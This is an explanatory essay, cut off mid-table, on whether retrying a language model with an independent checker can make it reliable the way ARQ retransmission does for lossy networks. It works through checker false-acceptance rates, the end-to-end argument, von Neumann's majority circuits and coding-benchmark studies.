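# Retries with independent checking: can they make an unreliable AI component reliable, as retransmission does for lossy networks?

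## How networks get reliable delivery from unreliable links

Retrying with independent checking is a way to get dependable results from a component that often fails. The system tests each output and runs the component again if the output fails the test. Computer networks have worked this way for decades. Radio and telephone links lose data and flip bits, yet a file sent across them nearly always arrives complete and correct, because the receiving machine checks each piece and the sending machine resends any that were lost or corrupted.

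Developers now apply the same method to artificial intelligence. A language model writes a computer program, a proof or an answer. A test suite, a proof checker, a second model or a person then accepts or rejects it, and after a rejection the model tries again. The model is the *generator*, whatever accepts or rejects its output is the *checker*, and each output for a given problem is an *attempt*. If the comparison with networks holds, a mediocre generator with a good checker makes a reliable system, and allowing more attempts makes it more reliable. Whether it holds depends on why the method works for networks.

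### Send, check, acknowledge, repeat

Engineers call the network method automatic repeat request, or ARQ. The textbook chapter LibreTexts' *Reliable Transmission* gives the term as a name for the general strategy of building reliable delivery out of acknowledgments and timeouts. In its simplest form, stop-and-wait, the sender has only one packet under way at a time:

1. The sender cuts the data into packets and gives each packet a sequence number.
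2. It computes a short check value from the packet's bits and appends it. The usual choice is a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC. The sender treats the bits as the coefficients of a long polynomial, divides by a fixed polynomial that both ends know, and appends the remainder. The X.25 standard for packet networks, for example, uses X^16 + X^12 + X^5 + 1, which leaves a remainder of 16 bits.
3. The sender transmits the packet and starts a timer.
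4. The receiver repeats the division on the bits that arrived. If the remainder agrees, the receiver keeps the packet and returns a short message, the acknowledgment. If the remainder disagrees, the receiver throws the packet away and sends nothing.
5. If the acknowledgment arrives in time, the sender goes on to the next packet. If the timer runs out, the sender transmits the same packet again.

The sender cannot distinguish between a lost packet, a damaged packet and a lost acknowledgment, but it does not need to, because it retransmits the packet in all three cases.

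Packets need sequence numbers because acknowledgments can get lost. Suppose packet 0 arrives intact but its acknowledgment is lost. The sender times out and transmits packet 0 again, and without a sequence number the receiver can't tell whether the second packet is a repeat or the next piece of the file. Eytan Modiano, in an MIT lecture on the protocol, adds that acknowledgments need numbers too, since a late one for packet 0 could be mistaken for an acknowledgment of packet 1. In Modiano's version, the receiver sends back the number of the packet it is waiting for. The numbers can alternate between 0 and 1, provided that packets stay in order on the link, the CRC never misses an error and both ends start in the correct state.

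Stop-and-wait is slow over long distances. MIT's *6.02 Tutorial Problems* describe a 40-kilobit-per-second link to the Moon, about 1.5 light-seconds away. Sending a one-kilobyte packet takes 0.2 seconds, and the sender then waits 3 seconds for the acknowledgment, so the link carries data only about 6% of the time. For spacecraft near Mars, with a round trip of about 25 minutes, Pollara and Ekroot (1995), in *Analysis of Automatic Repeat Request Methods for Deep-Space Downlinks*, dismiss stop-and-wait as impractical. They prefer selective repeat, in which the transmitter keeps sending, stores copies of the packets in a buffer and resends only those the receiver requests. This saves time without changing the basic method of checking and resending.

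Detecting damage also takes less redundant data than repairing it at the receiver. A few extra bits are enough to detect damage, but the receiver needs more to work out which bits changed. Stephen Wicker, in the final report of Georgia Tech's *Error Control Coding Simulator* project (1993), writes that for the same number of added symbols, ARQ gives significantly better reliability than correction at the receiver. However, ARQ lowers throughput because repeats take up time on the link.

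### What repetition does to the odds

Let s be the probability that one try gets through. If the tries are independent, the probability that n of them all fail is (1 − s) multiplied by itself n times:

(1 − s)^n

If each try succeeds with probability s = 0.9, three tries all fail once in a thousand cases, and ten tries all fail once in ten billion. Even a link that loses half of its packets fails twenty times in a row only about once in a million.

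Suppose each try succeeds with probability s, and let E be the expected number of tries. The sender always makes one try, and with probability 1 − s it fails and the sender has to start again. So E = 1 + (1 − s)E, which gives E = 1/s. At s = 0.9, the average packet needs 1.11 tries. If acknowledgments can also be lost, both the packet and its acknowledgment must get through before the sender can move on. A link that loses packets with probability a and acknowledgments with probability b needs 1/((1 − a)(1 − b)) transmissions on average, a result derived in the MIT problems. With 10% losses in each direction, the average is 1.23.

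Pollara and Ekroot's analysis gives the same formulas in engineering notation. If a frame fails to decode with probability P, the share of the data still missing after R retransmissions is P^(R+1), and with no limit on retransmissions the average transmitting time is 1/(1 − P) times that of a single pass. At one setting of their spacecraft link, a single pass left 1.3% of the frames undecodable. Retransmitting those frames until they decoded took 1.3% more transmitting time and delivered the data virtually free of error. Three retransmissions would have reduced the missing share to about 3 in 100 million.

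Retransmission is attractive because the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of tries, while the average number of transmissions hardly rises, since most packets need only one. But this calculation includes only failures that the receiver detects. Pollara and Ekroot state that they ignore undetected errors, which was reasonable for their code. When a frame contained too many errors to repair, the chance that the decoder would produce a wrong frame was below 5 in 100 trillion.

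### The errors that retries leave behind

Undetected errors need a separate formula. Lin (1985), in *A Concatenated Coding Scheme for Error Control*, a report to NASA, gives each try three possible results. The receiver correctly accepts the block, with probability P_c; accepts a damaged block, with probability P_e; or rejects the block and asks for a repeat, with probability P_r = 1 − P_c − P_e.

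Follow a packet through the loop. The receiver accepts a wrong version on the first try with probability P_e, on the second with probability P_r × P_e, on the third with probability P_r² × P_e, and so on. The probability of accepting a correct version runs through the same series with P_c in place of P_e. Both series contain the same factor, 1 + P_r + P_r² and so on, and it cancels when one divides the wrong acceptances by all acceptances. What remains is

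share of accepted packets that are wrong = P_e / (P_c + P_e)

The ratio does not depend on the number of tries, because stopping after three tries, or three hundred, cuts both series off at the same place. More retries raise the share of packets that get delivered at all, but they don't change the share of accepted packets that are correct. That share depends only on how often a single try produces an undetected error compared with a correct packet.

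For a network the number is tiny. A 32-bit check value has about 4.3 billion possible settings, so a packet scrambled at random will match its appended value about once in 4 billion cases. Short bursts of damage are common on real links, and a 32-bit CRC catches every burst of 32 bits or fewer. If the link damages 10% of packets, P_c is 0.9, P_e is 0.1 divided by 4 billion, and one accepted packet in 36 billion is wrong. With packets of 1,500 bytes, that is one bad packet in 54 terabytes. The survey *Automatic-repeat-request error control schemes* (1983) describes such transmission as virtually error-free if the designer chooses the error-detecting code properly.

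The same formula shows how the result depends on the link as well as on the check:

| Share of packets damaged | Damage that the check misses | Average tries per accepted packet | Accepted packets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 4 billion | 1.1 | 1 in 36 billion |
| 90% | 1 in 4 billion | 10 | 1 in 440 million |
| 99.9% | 1 in 4 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| all but 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 4 billion | 2 billion | 1 in 2 |
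| 10% | 1 in 65,536 (a 16-bit check) | 1.1 | 1 in 590,000 |

The check in the fourth row is as good as the one in the first, but half of the packets it accepts are wrong, because intact packets have become as rare as damaged packets that pass it. No real link runs at this setting, but the row shows that even a good check protects the user only while intact packets are much more common than damaged ones that pass.

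### The gateway that swapped bytes

All of this concerns damage on the link. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, asked how much a reliable link helps someone who wants to move a file. Their example is "careful file transfer" from computer A's disk to computer B's. A program at A reads the file from disk and hands it to the network software, which splits it into packets. The network carries the packets to B, where a program reassembles them and writes the file to disk.

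The transfer can go wrong at any stage. The disk at A may return bad data. The software at either end may make a mistake while copying the file between areas of memory, or the processor or memory may have a momentary fault during the copying. The network may lose, alter or duplicate a packet, and either computer may crash partway through. Hardening each stage separately would require, among other things, correct programs throughout, and the person who writes the file transfer application does not write all of those programs.

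Saltzer and colleagues propose a single check at the end. After the transfer, the program at B reads the new copy back from B's disk, computes its checksum and sends the result to A, which compares it with the checksum stored with the original file. The transfer counts as done only if the two match; otherwise the program starts again from the beginning. This check covers every threat on the list, as well as any the designer did not think of, because it tests whether B's disk holds a correct copy, which is what the user wanted.

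A network that guarantees perfect delivery removes only one threat from that list, so the application still has to make its own final check. Correctness depends on that check, and the network's guarantee affects only how often a transfer has to be repeated. Saltzer and colleagues grant that this can matter a good deal for speed, since resending a long file because of one bad packet is wasteful. Their general principle, the end-to-end argument, is that a function of this kind can be complete and correct only with the help of the application at the end points.

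"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" applies the same argument to acknowledgments. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a confirmation whenever it delivered a message to the target computer, but this was of little use to applications. Their users wanted to know whether the computer had acted on the message, and it could fail to do so even after the message arrived. Only the target application can confirm that the action was completed.

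The paper also describes a real case at M.I.T., where a network of several local networks joined by gateways used a checksum on every hop from one gateway to the next. Programmers knew about the checksum and assumed the network was reliable. However, nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory, and one gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million as it copied data from its input buffer to its output buffer. The gateway then computed a new, valid checksum for the altered packet. At that rate, a file of 100,000 bytes had roughly a one-in-ten chance of damage each time it went through. Many source files of an operating system went through repeatedly, and the owners of the corrupted files had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

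Retries could not have helped those owners, because a retry starts only when a check fails, and none did. The per-hop checksum worked as designed, but it was meant to catch only changes between one gateway's output and the next gateway's input, and the fault occurred outside that stretch.

### How often damage gets past the link check

Stone and Partridge, in *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree* (2000), measured how often packets on the internet are damaged without the link checks detecting it. They relied on two kinds of check that most internet traffic passes through. Each link applies its own CRC, usually of 32 bits, which the next machine removes and replaces. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which handles retransmission between the two end computers, adds a 16-bit checksum that the sender calculates once and the receiver verifies. A packet that passes the CRC on its last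 link but fails the TCP checksum was damaged somewhere the link checks do not cover.

If only links damaged packets, such packets would hardly exist, because the CRCs should catch all but one error in 4 billion. Stone and Partridge's abstract for the conference programme, based on 100,000 failed packets, reported that 1 packet in 30,000 failed the TCP checksum. Their full paper drew on nearly 500,000 failed packets and gives a range of 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 32,000, depending on where the measurements were made. They sorted the failures into nearly 100 patterns, which let them infer a likely cause for about half, but they could not explain the rest. These likely causes came from every level of the system, from memory faults to bugs in the TCP software.

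Some damage must also get past the TCP checksum. A 16-bit check misses one random error in 65,536, so if 1 packet in 30,000 carries damage that has passed the link checks, about 1 packet in 2 billion should reach the application damaged. The programme abstract's estimate was ten times higher, at 1 in 200 million, and the full paper's range runs from 1 in 16 million to 1 in 10 billion. The random-error figure calls for caution because faulty copying repeats particular mistakes instead of scrambling data evenly, and the miss rate for a particular mistake can be anything from zero to one. For example, the TCP checksum is a sum of 16-bit words, so it stays the same when two words trade places.

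So the figure of one in 4 billion is correct, but it applies only to one kind of damage on one part of the path. Most of the errors that reached users came from elsewhere, and nobody could have calculated their rates from the length of the check value.

### What the method takes for granted

ARQ has such a good record because networks meet a set of conditions, most of which engineers seldom need to spell out:

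1. Every try can succeed. If s is zero, (1 − s)^n stays at one for every n. Georgia Tech's report describes what happens when a channel gets so bad that every packet arrives with at least one wrong symbol: ARQ "fails catastrophically", because the sender repeats for ever and the receiver accepts nothing. Engineers then have to change the method, for instance by letting the receiver combine several damaged copies into one good one.

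2. Failures do not persist. The formula (1 − s)^n treats each try as a fresh draw with the same odds. Real channels keep to this only roughly, and Lugand, Costello and Deng (1989), in *Parity Retransmission Hybrid ARQ Using Rate 1/2 Convolutional Codes*, model one that switches between quiet and noisy spells. Saltzer and colleagues would read two or more failures of the same file transfer as a sign that some part of the system needs repair.

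3. The check almost never passes damaged data. Modiano's argument that stop-and-wait works correctly assumes a CRC that never misses. No real check is that good: Simmons (1993), in *End-To-End Reliable Communication in Data Networks*, considers undetected errors inevitable in any system, however many check fields it has, and makes it the designer's aim to bring their rate down to a level that users can accept.

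4. The check has a reference to compare with. The sender holds the correct packet and computes the check value from it. The receiver only has to decide whether its copy matches the original, and can do so without any idea of what the data means. A file full of false statements passes the check as easily as a true one, and from the network's point of view it should.

5. Repeats do no harm. A second copy of a packet costs a little time, and the receiver recognises it by its sequence number and drops it. An application that issues the same order twice needs a safeguard of its own.

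6. Nobody aims the damage at the check. Electrical noise has no tendency to produce errors that leave the CRC remainder unchanged. A person who wants to alter a packet can simply compute a new CRC, since the polynomial is public. For that reason Saltzer and colleagues leave it to the application to verify that a message is authentic, and a designer who expects tampering uses cryptography for the purpose.

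Some of these conditions are easier to detect than others when they fail. If no try can succeed, or failures persist, the sender runs out of tries and somebody notices. But if the check is weak, lacks a proper reference or faces an opponent, the system keeps delivering packets and reporting success, as the M.I.T. gateway did.

### Sampling, temperature and the two errors of a checker

Retrying a language model is useful only if its answer can differ between attempts. A model writes in tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this random drawing, called *sampling*, the same question can produce different answers on different attempts.

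*Temperature* is the setting that controls how much the draws vary. The software divides every score by the temperature T before it converts the scores, so that a token with score z_i has probability

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take two candidate tokens with scores 2 and 1. At T = 1 the first has a probability of 73%, at T = 0.5 it has 88%, and at T = 2 it has 62%. As T approaches zero the top-scoring token wins every time, and a second attempt at the same question reproduces the first, apart from small numerical differences between runs. The source of the variation is thus in a different place than in ARQ. A network sends the same packet again through new noise. A language model faces the same question again with the same knowledge, and only the draw is new.

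A checker can accept a wrong output, which is a *false acceptance*, or reject a correct one, which is a *false rejection*. The *false acceptance rate*, α, is the chance that it accepts an output that is wrong. The *true acceptance rate*, β, is the chance that it accepts an output that is correct, so the false rejection rate is 1 − β. A false rejection usually leads to another attempt, but a false acceptance ends the loop and gives the user a wrong answer that the checker has approved. For a 32-bit CRC and random damage, α is about one in 4 billion, and β is exactly 1 because undamaged bits always give the same remainder.

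## What the retry loop buys and what it cannot buy

A CRC has such a small false acceptance rate that network engineers can usually leave it out of the calculation. Most checkers of AI output are not that good, so the arithmetic of the loop needs three rates: p for the generator, and α and β for the checker. The loop runs as follows:

1. Draw an output from the generator.
2. Give the output to the checker.
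3. If the checker accepts it, return it and stop.
4. If the checker rejects it, start again at step 1, up to a limit of T attempts.
5. After T rejections, return nothing. This is *abstention*.

Take a single problem and suppose that every attempt at it succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before. An attempt can pass the checker in two ways. Either the output is correct and the checker accepts it, with probability pβ, or the output is wrong and the checker accepts it anyway, with probability (1 − p)α. The chance that one attempt ends in acceptance is therefore

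q = pβ + (1 − p)α

The loop abstains only after T rejections in a row, which happens with probability (1 − q)^T. So it returns something with probability

1 − (1 − q)^T

Attempt k happens only if the previous k − 1 attempts all failed the check, which has probability (1 − q)^(k−1). Adding these probabilities from k = 1 to k = T gives the expected number of attempts, (1 − (1 − q)^T)/q, which is at most 1/q.

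That leaves r, the share of returned answers that are correct. Lin's formula for undetected network errors carries over, with pβ in place of P_c and (1 − p)α in place of P_e. Lin's version gives the wrong share, and the correct share is

r = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

As with packets, the limit on attempts, T, does not appear in it.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical account of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, derives all of these formulas. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) expresses the chance that the user gets a correct answer as r times the chance that the loop returns anything. Retries raise only the chance that it returns something. Iyengar also proves that a system that draws all T outputs first and then picks at random among those that passed does no better than one that stops at the first acceptance, even though it makes more attempts.

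### The same checker on an easy and a hard problem

Suppose the checker accepts 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. On a problem the generator solves 60% of the time, pβ is 0.57 and (1 − p)α is 0.04, so r is 0.57/0.61, or about 93%. On a problem it solves 5% of the time, pβ is 0.0475 and (1 − p)α is 0.095, so r is 33%, which means that two out of three answers the same checker approves are wrong.

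| Success rate p | Attempts allowed | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Correct share of returned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 57.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% | 93% |
| 60% | 5 | 92.6% | 6.5% | 0.9% | 93% |
| 60% | 20 | 93.4% | 6.6% | under 0.01% | 93% |
| 5% | 1 | 4.8% | 9.5% | 85.8% | 33% |
| 5% | 5 | 17.9% | 35.8% | 46.4% | 33% |
| 5% | 20 | 31.8% | 63.6% | 4.6% | 33% |

On the hard problem, going from one attempt to twenty makes both correct and wrong answers almost seven times as likely, and wrong answers were already more likely than correct ones with one attempt. Retrying would look like a success to someone who counted only the correct answers.

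Wrongly accepted outputs also do less harm when the loop makes few attempts. Iyengar proves that they lower the loop's chance of a correct answer by at most T × α, compared with α = 0. In the 5% case, a loop whose checker never accepted a wrong output would deliver a correct answer 22% of the time with five attempts, against 18% in the table. With twenty attempts, the figures are 62% and 32%. The gap grows because each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong output to pass and end the search before a correct one turns up.

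The dependence on p matters to anyone who collects accepted outputs as training data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) works out the case β = 1 for mathematical reasoning and shows that the share of accepted samples that are wrong always rises as the model's ability falls, however many samples are drawn. Drawing more samples does change the data set as a whole, because problems the model can hardly solve become more likely to contribute an accepted solution, correct or not.

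How small does α have to be? Solving the formula for α gives

α = β × p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r

For 99.9% of returned answers to be correct at p = 0.6, α can be at most 0.14%, about one seventieth of the 10% assumed above. At p = 0.05 the limit is 0.005%, so the checker can accept at most one in every 20,000 wrong outputs. As a rule of thumb for hard problems, half of the accepted answers are wrong when α is about equal to p, and the loop is trustworthy only when α is far below p.

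Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found the same limit in an experiment on how to allocate attempts. Bae replayed stored language model outputs on four sets of hard problems, with average success rates between 1% and 9% and a budget of 16 attempts per problem. Bae compared taking the unsolved problems in turn with concentrating on those that a related model had solved before. With an error-free checker, concentrating solved up to 14 percentage points more of the problems. This gain shrank by about 40% at a false acceptance rate of 2%, and almost disappeared at 5%. A false rejection rate of 20% barely reduced it. A problem leaves the queue once the checker accepts an answer, right or wrong, and if the false acceptance rate α is 5%, 16 attempts at a problem the model can never solve will produce at least one false acceptance 56% of the time.

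If α is exactly zero, r is 100% for any p above zero, and the reasoning about networks applies fully. A generator that succeeds only once in a thousand attempts is then slow and expensive, but every answer it delivers is correct.

### Retries make a strict checker affordable

False rejections do so little harm because the loop can try again. In the 60% example, raising β from 0.95 to its maximum of 1 lifts r only from 93.4% to 93.8%. Lowering α can raise r much more, because α can fall by a factor of a thousand.

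Retries can therefore raise r indirectly, by making a stricter checker practical. Most checkers that produce a score can be made stricter by changing the threshold, which lowers both α and β. Suppose a strict setting accepts only half of the correct outputs but only one in a thousand wrong ones. At p = 0.6, r rises to 99.9%. With one attempt, the system would return a correct answer only 30% of the time, down from 57%. With up to twenty attempts, it returns an answer 99.9% of the time and needs 3.3 attempts on average.

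In Iyengar's data, software agents wrote patches for SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and a language model estimated whether each patch was good. With only one patch per issue, discarding those that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter discarded correct patches and there were no others to replace them. Iyengar's planning method, which picks the setting with the best predicted result, used no filter for one patch, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

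### Independent checks multiply the odds

The formula for r becomes simpler in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A success rate of 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Dividing r by 1 − r gives

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × β/α

A check thus multiplies the odds of correctness by β/α, which Aksu calls the verification odds law. With β = 0.95 and α = 0.10, the factor is 9.5. Odds of 1.5 become 14.25, which is the 93% from before, and odds of 1/19 become 1/2, which is the 33%.

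Now let several checkers examine each output, and return it only if all of them accept. If their errors are independent, each check multiplies the odds again, and k checks of the same quality multiply them by (β/α)^k. Here the hopeful comparison with networks is at its strongest, because reliability now does improve exponentially, with the number of checks in the role that the number of tries has in ARQ. The loop still needs retries, since a correct output has to get past every checker:

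| Independent checks | r at p = 60% | Average attempts at p = 60% | r at p = 5% | Average attempts at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.4% | 1.6 | 33.3% | 7.0 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 1.8 | 82.6% | 18.3 |
| 3 | 99.92% | 1.9 | 97.8% | 22.8 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 2.0 | 99.8% | 24.5 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 2.2 | 99.98% | 25.8 |

Five mediocre checkers turn a generator that is wrong 19 times out of 20 into a system that errs about once in 4,000 answers, at a cost of some 26 attempts per answer. To reach a target r, the number of checks has to be at least

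k = [ln(r/(1 − r)) + ln((1 − p)/p)] / ln(β/α)

which grows only with the logarithm of the target odds. Each further factor of ten in reliability costs about one more check when β/α is near 10.

Aksu's own example uses a weaker generator, which is right 55% of the time, and weaker checks, with β = 0.8 and α = 0.2. Each check an answer passes multiplies the odds that it is right by 4. Five such checks bring the error rate below one in a thousand, using a few dozen calls in all. Without a checker, taking the majority answer from repeated calls to the generator would require about 1,400 samples to reach the same error rate, by a standard bound.

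The two methods also have different minimum requirements. Majority voting on a yes-or-no question works only if the generator is right more than half the time; below that, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Checking has no such requirement for p and needs only β to be larger than α. Aksu proves that enough independent copies of any such checker, however weak, can bring r as close to 100% as one likes. If β = α, checks give no information, however many are run.

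All of this requires the checkers to be independent, meaning that if the first accepts a wrong output, the chance that the second accepts it too is still α, no higher than for any other wrong output. Running the same test suite twice fails this condition because the second run accepts everything the first accepted, so its β/α is 1 and the odds don't change. Whether two different checkers meet the condition is an empirical question, and Aksu states explicitly that checks which reread the same evidence add nothing beyond the best possible judgment of that evidence.

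### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The problem of getting reliable results from unreliable parts is older than AI. In lectures at the California Institute of Technology, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a reliable computing machine from switching elements that each malfunction with a small probability ε. Aksu presents the odds law as a successor to this work.

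Von Neumann's basic method had no checker. It ran three copies of a circuit and fed their outputs into a "majority organ", a component that outputs whatever at least two of its three inputs agree on. Let η be the chance that one copy is wrong, and ε the chance that the majority organ itself fails. If nothing is known about how the copies' errors are related, the best general guarantee is that the result is wrong with probability at most ε + 3η, which is no improvement on a single copy. If the errors are independent, and the copies would all agree when working properly, that probability is at most about ε + 3η², because two copies have to fail at once. With η at 5% and ε at 0.1%, the general guarantee is 15.1% and the guarantee for independent errors is 0.8%.

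Von Neumann also pointed out that a machine's output comes from some last component, so the machine cannot be more reliable than that component, however good the rest is. The checker sets a similar limit on the retry loop.

Von Neumann got around the limit by having no single last component. He proposed carrying every signal on a bundle of lines, and reading the bundle as "yes" if at least 93% of the lines are active and as "no" if at most 7% are. With components that malfunction once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 lines still gives a wrong or unclear signal about 3% of the time, but with 20,000 lines the figure drops below one in a billion billion. This method also has a threshold, since no bundle is large enough if the components malfunction more than about 1.1% of the time.

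The design needs independence at every stage, but lines that branch off from the same component carry the same error. Von Neumann therefore mixed the lines of each bundle between stages so that lines with a shared origin would not meet again in the same majority organ. He also concedes in the lectures that a constant malfunction rate is "an unrealistic assumption", since the rate may depend on the inputs, on what happened earlier and on the individual component. For vacuum tubes, this was a refinement to deal with later, but a language model's chance of error depends on its input more than on anything else.

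Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, call this problem *reliability amplification*. They start with an AI agent that misbehaves with some small probability ε. One proposal is to have three copies of the agent discuss a decision, each propose an action, and then vote on the proposals. If the copies fail independently, the probability that two of them fail together is about 3ε², so a failure rate of 1% could fall to about 0.03%.

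That figure is a best case. If one of the three copies is bad, the two good ones must recognize a good proposal. This is harder than counting votes on a yes-or-no signal because many different actions may be acceptable. If there are 99 good actions and one bad one, and good copies cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one, the vote is no better than a random pick. The scheme therefore needs some ability to check proposals. It also assumes that ε is small on every input. On a question where each copy fails 90% of the time, voting increases the failure rate, because the majority of three independent copies fails 97% of the time.

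Errors must be independent among the checkers in Aksu's method, among the copies in von Neumann's circuits, and among the agents in the voting method. The retry loop with a single checker has a weaker requirement, which is that the checker's α and β hold for the outputs this generator produces on this problem.

### Testing the ceiling on real programs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether a weak model with many retries can replace a strong one. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. Each task comes with a description and a few unit tests, which run the submitted code on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Other researchers had already extended both collections with many more tests per task, creating HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues used the original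 tests as the checker and the extended tests to decide whether an accepted program was correct.

The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, and included Meta's Llama 3.1 and Code Llama and Cohere's Command family. Stroebl and colleagues sampled at least 200 programs per task from each model for HumanEval+ and 50 for MBPP+, at a temperature of 0.8. They left out tasks with faulty test suites, including tasks where every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones.

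In a typical false acceptance, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program picked out the right numbers but converted each to an integer, so 2.5 became 2. The program passed because the original tests contained only integers. Other accepted programs dropped duplicates from a list they were supposed to sort, or ran too slowly on large inputs.

From these data, Stroebl and colleagues calculated the accuracy that each model would reach with unlimited attempts. For a given task, this ceiling is r, the share of accepted programs that also pass the extended tests. Weaker models had lower ceilings, and the relation was close to linear across model families. Several models had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no number of retries could bring them level with it. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128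 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on those tasks.

Stroebl and colleagues describe this as weaker models producing "false positives" at a higher rate. They measured 1 − r, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which depends on p as well as on α, so their result does not show that the tests are worse at catching weak models' errors. Iyengar calculated α itself for 17 models on the same HumanEval programs and found the opposite. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Presumably the mistakes that a strong model still makes are the subtle ones that a short test suite misses.

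Both findings fit the formula. Suppose a weak model solves a task 10% of the time with α = 1.5%, a strong one solves it 90% of the time with α = 31%, and the tests never reject a correct program. The wrong share is then 12% for the weak model and 3% for the strong one. The strong model is still the better choice, but its wrong share would have been below 0.2% if α had stayed at 1.5%. A designer who switches to a better generator therefore cannot reuse the old α, and Iyengar recommends measuring the checker again after each such change.

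These experiments date from 2024, and their strongest model is now several generations old. Iyengar's analysis from October 2026 reuses the same programs. Bae generated new samples, but from small Qwen2.5 models, and leaves open whether the effects are as large for frontier reasoning models. The formula does not depend on the model's generation. A better model has a higher p, and so a higher ceiling, on tasks like those in HumanEval, but people will also give it harder tasks, on which p may be low again.

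### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. In practice it is often worse, because a program with a hidden bug may go into use. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong one cost c, and an abstention count as 0. The expected value of the loop for one problem is

(1 − (1 − q)^T) × (r − c(1 − r))

The number of attempts affects only the first factor, which is always positive. If r is above c/(1 + c), more attempts are always better, as long as computation is free. If r is below that threshold, each attempt loses value on average, so it is best to make none. For c = 4, the threshold is 80%. With the checker from the earlier examples, r exceeds 80% only if the generator solves the problem at least 30% of the time.

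Stroebl and colleagues measured this trade-off on HumanEval with Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. They tested every attempt limit up to 200, scoring a correct program as 1, no accepted program as 0, and an accepted wrong program as a loss of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of the stored programs. At a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. At high enough losses, the best limit was zero.

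Under the formula for a single problem, the best number of attempts is either zero or as many as possible. A small limit above zero arises when success rates differ between tasks and a task's difficulty is not known in advance. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so r is 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. One rejection lowers the chance that the task is easy from 58% to 17%, and a second lowers it to 3%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is worth stopping after the second attempt.

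The best number of attempts varied a good deal between models. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so many more attempts were worthwhile with those models when costs were low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

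## Whether a retry is a fresh chance

The formulas for the retry loop assume that every attempt at a given problem succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before. This assumption can hold even though a language model that has failed at a problem once will often fail at it again. Problems differ in difficulty, so p varies between them, and a failure makes it more likely that the problem is one with a low p.

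When a model is sent the same prompt several times with the same settings, each answer is drawn afresh and nothing carries over from earlier attempts. Attempts at a single problem are therefore independent, like tosses of one coin. But the chance of success varies between problems, and a model may solve some nearly every time and others almost never. A failed first attempt is evidence that the problem is one the model usually fails, so a retry is likely to fail too.

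Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, tested whether attempts at the same problem are independent. They used published samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that had answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. If attempts within a session were linked, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions by more than chance allows. The excess variation they found corresponds to a correlation of 0.0007, where 1 would mean that all attempts in a session succeed or fail together. The test covered only one model at one temperature, but the result is what one would expect from the way the software draws its samples.

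### How unequal difficulty makes retries correlated

Let s be the average success rate over a set of problems. Pick a problem at random and make two attempts at it. If its success rate is p, both attempts succeed with probability p², so over the whole set this happens as often as the average of p². If the two results had nothing to do with each other, it would happen with probability s². The difference between the average of p² and s² is the variance of p. Dividing it by the variance of a single result, s(1 − s), puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives the correlation across retries:

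ρ = Var(p) / (s(1 − s))

ρ is 0 if all the problems are equally hard for the model, and 1 if the model always solves some of them and never solves the rest. It describes a model and a set of problems together. Someone who replaces middling problems with very easy and very hard ones, keeping the average the same, raises ρ without touching the model.

The same spread in difficulty lowers *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one of n attempts is correct. On a problem with success rate p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

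coverage = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)^n

Putting the average success rate s into the network formula, 1 − (1 − s)^n, overestimates the share of problems solved within two or more attempts, unless every problem has the same success rate. Take two problems with success rates of 30% and 70%. Two attempts both fail 49% of the time on the first problem and 9% of the time on the second, which averages 29%. Using the average success rate of 50% gives 25%. This happens because (1 − p)^n is a convex function of a problem's success rate p, so a problem below the average adds more to the unsolved share than one equally far above it takes away.

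A wider spread makes the gap very large. If half the problems have a success rate of 95% and the other half 5%, the average is again 50%, and ρ is 0.2025/0.25, or 0.81.

| Attempt n | Unsolved after n attempts if every p is 50% | Unsolved after n attempts in the two-group set | Correct share of answers accepted on attempt n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 25% | 45% | 51% |
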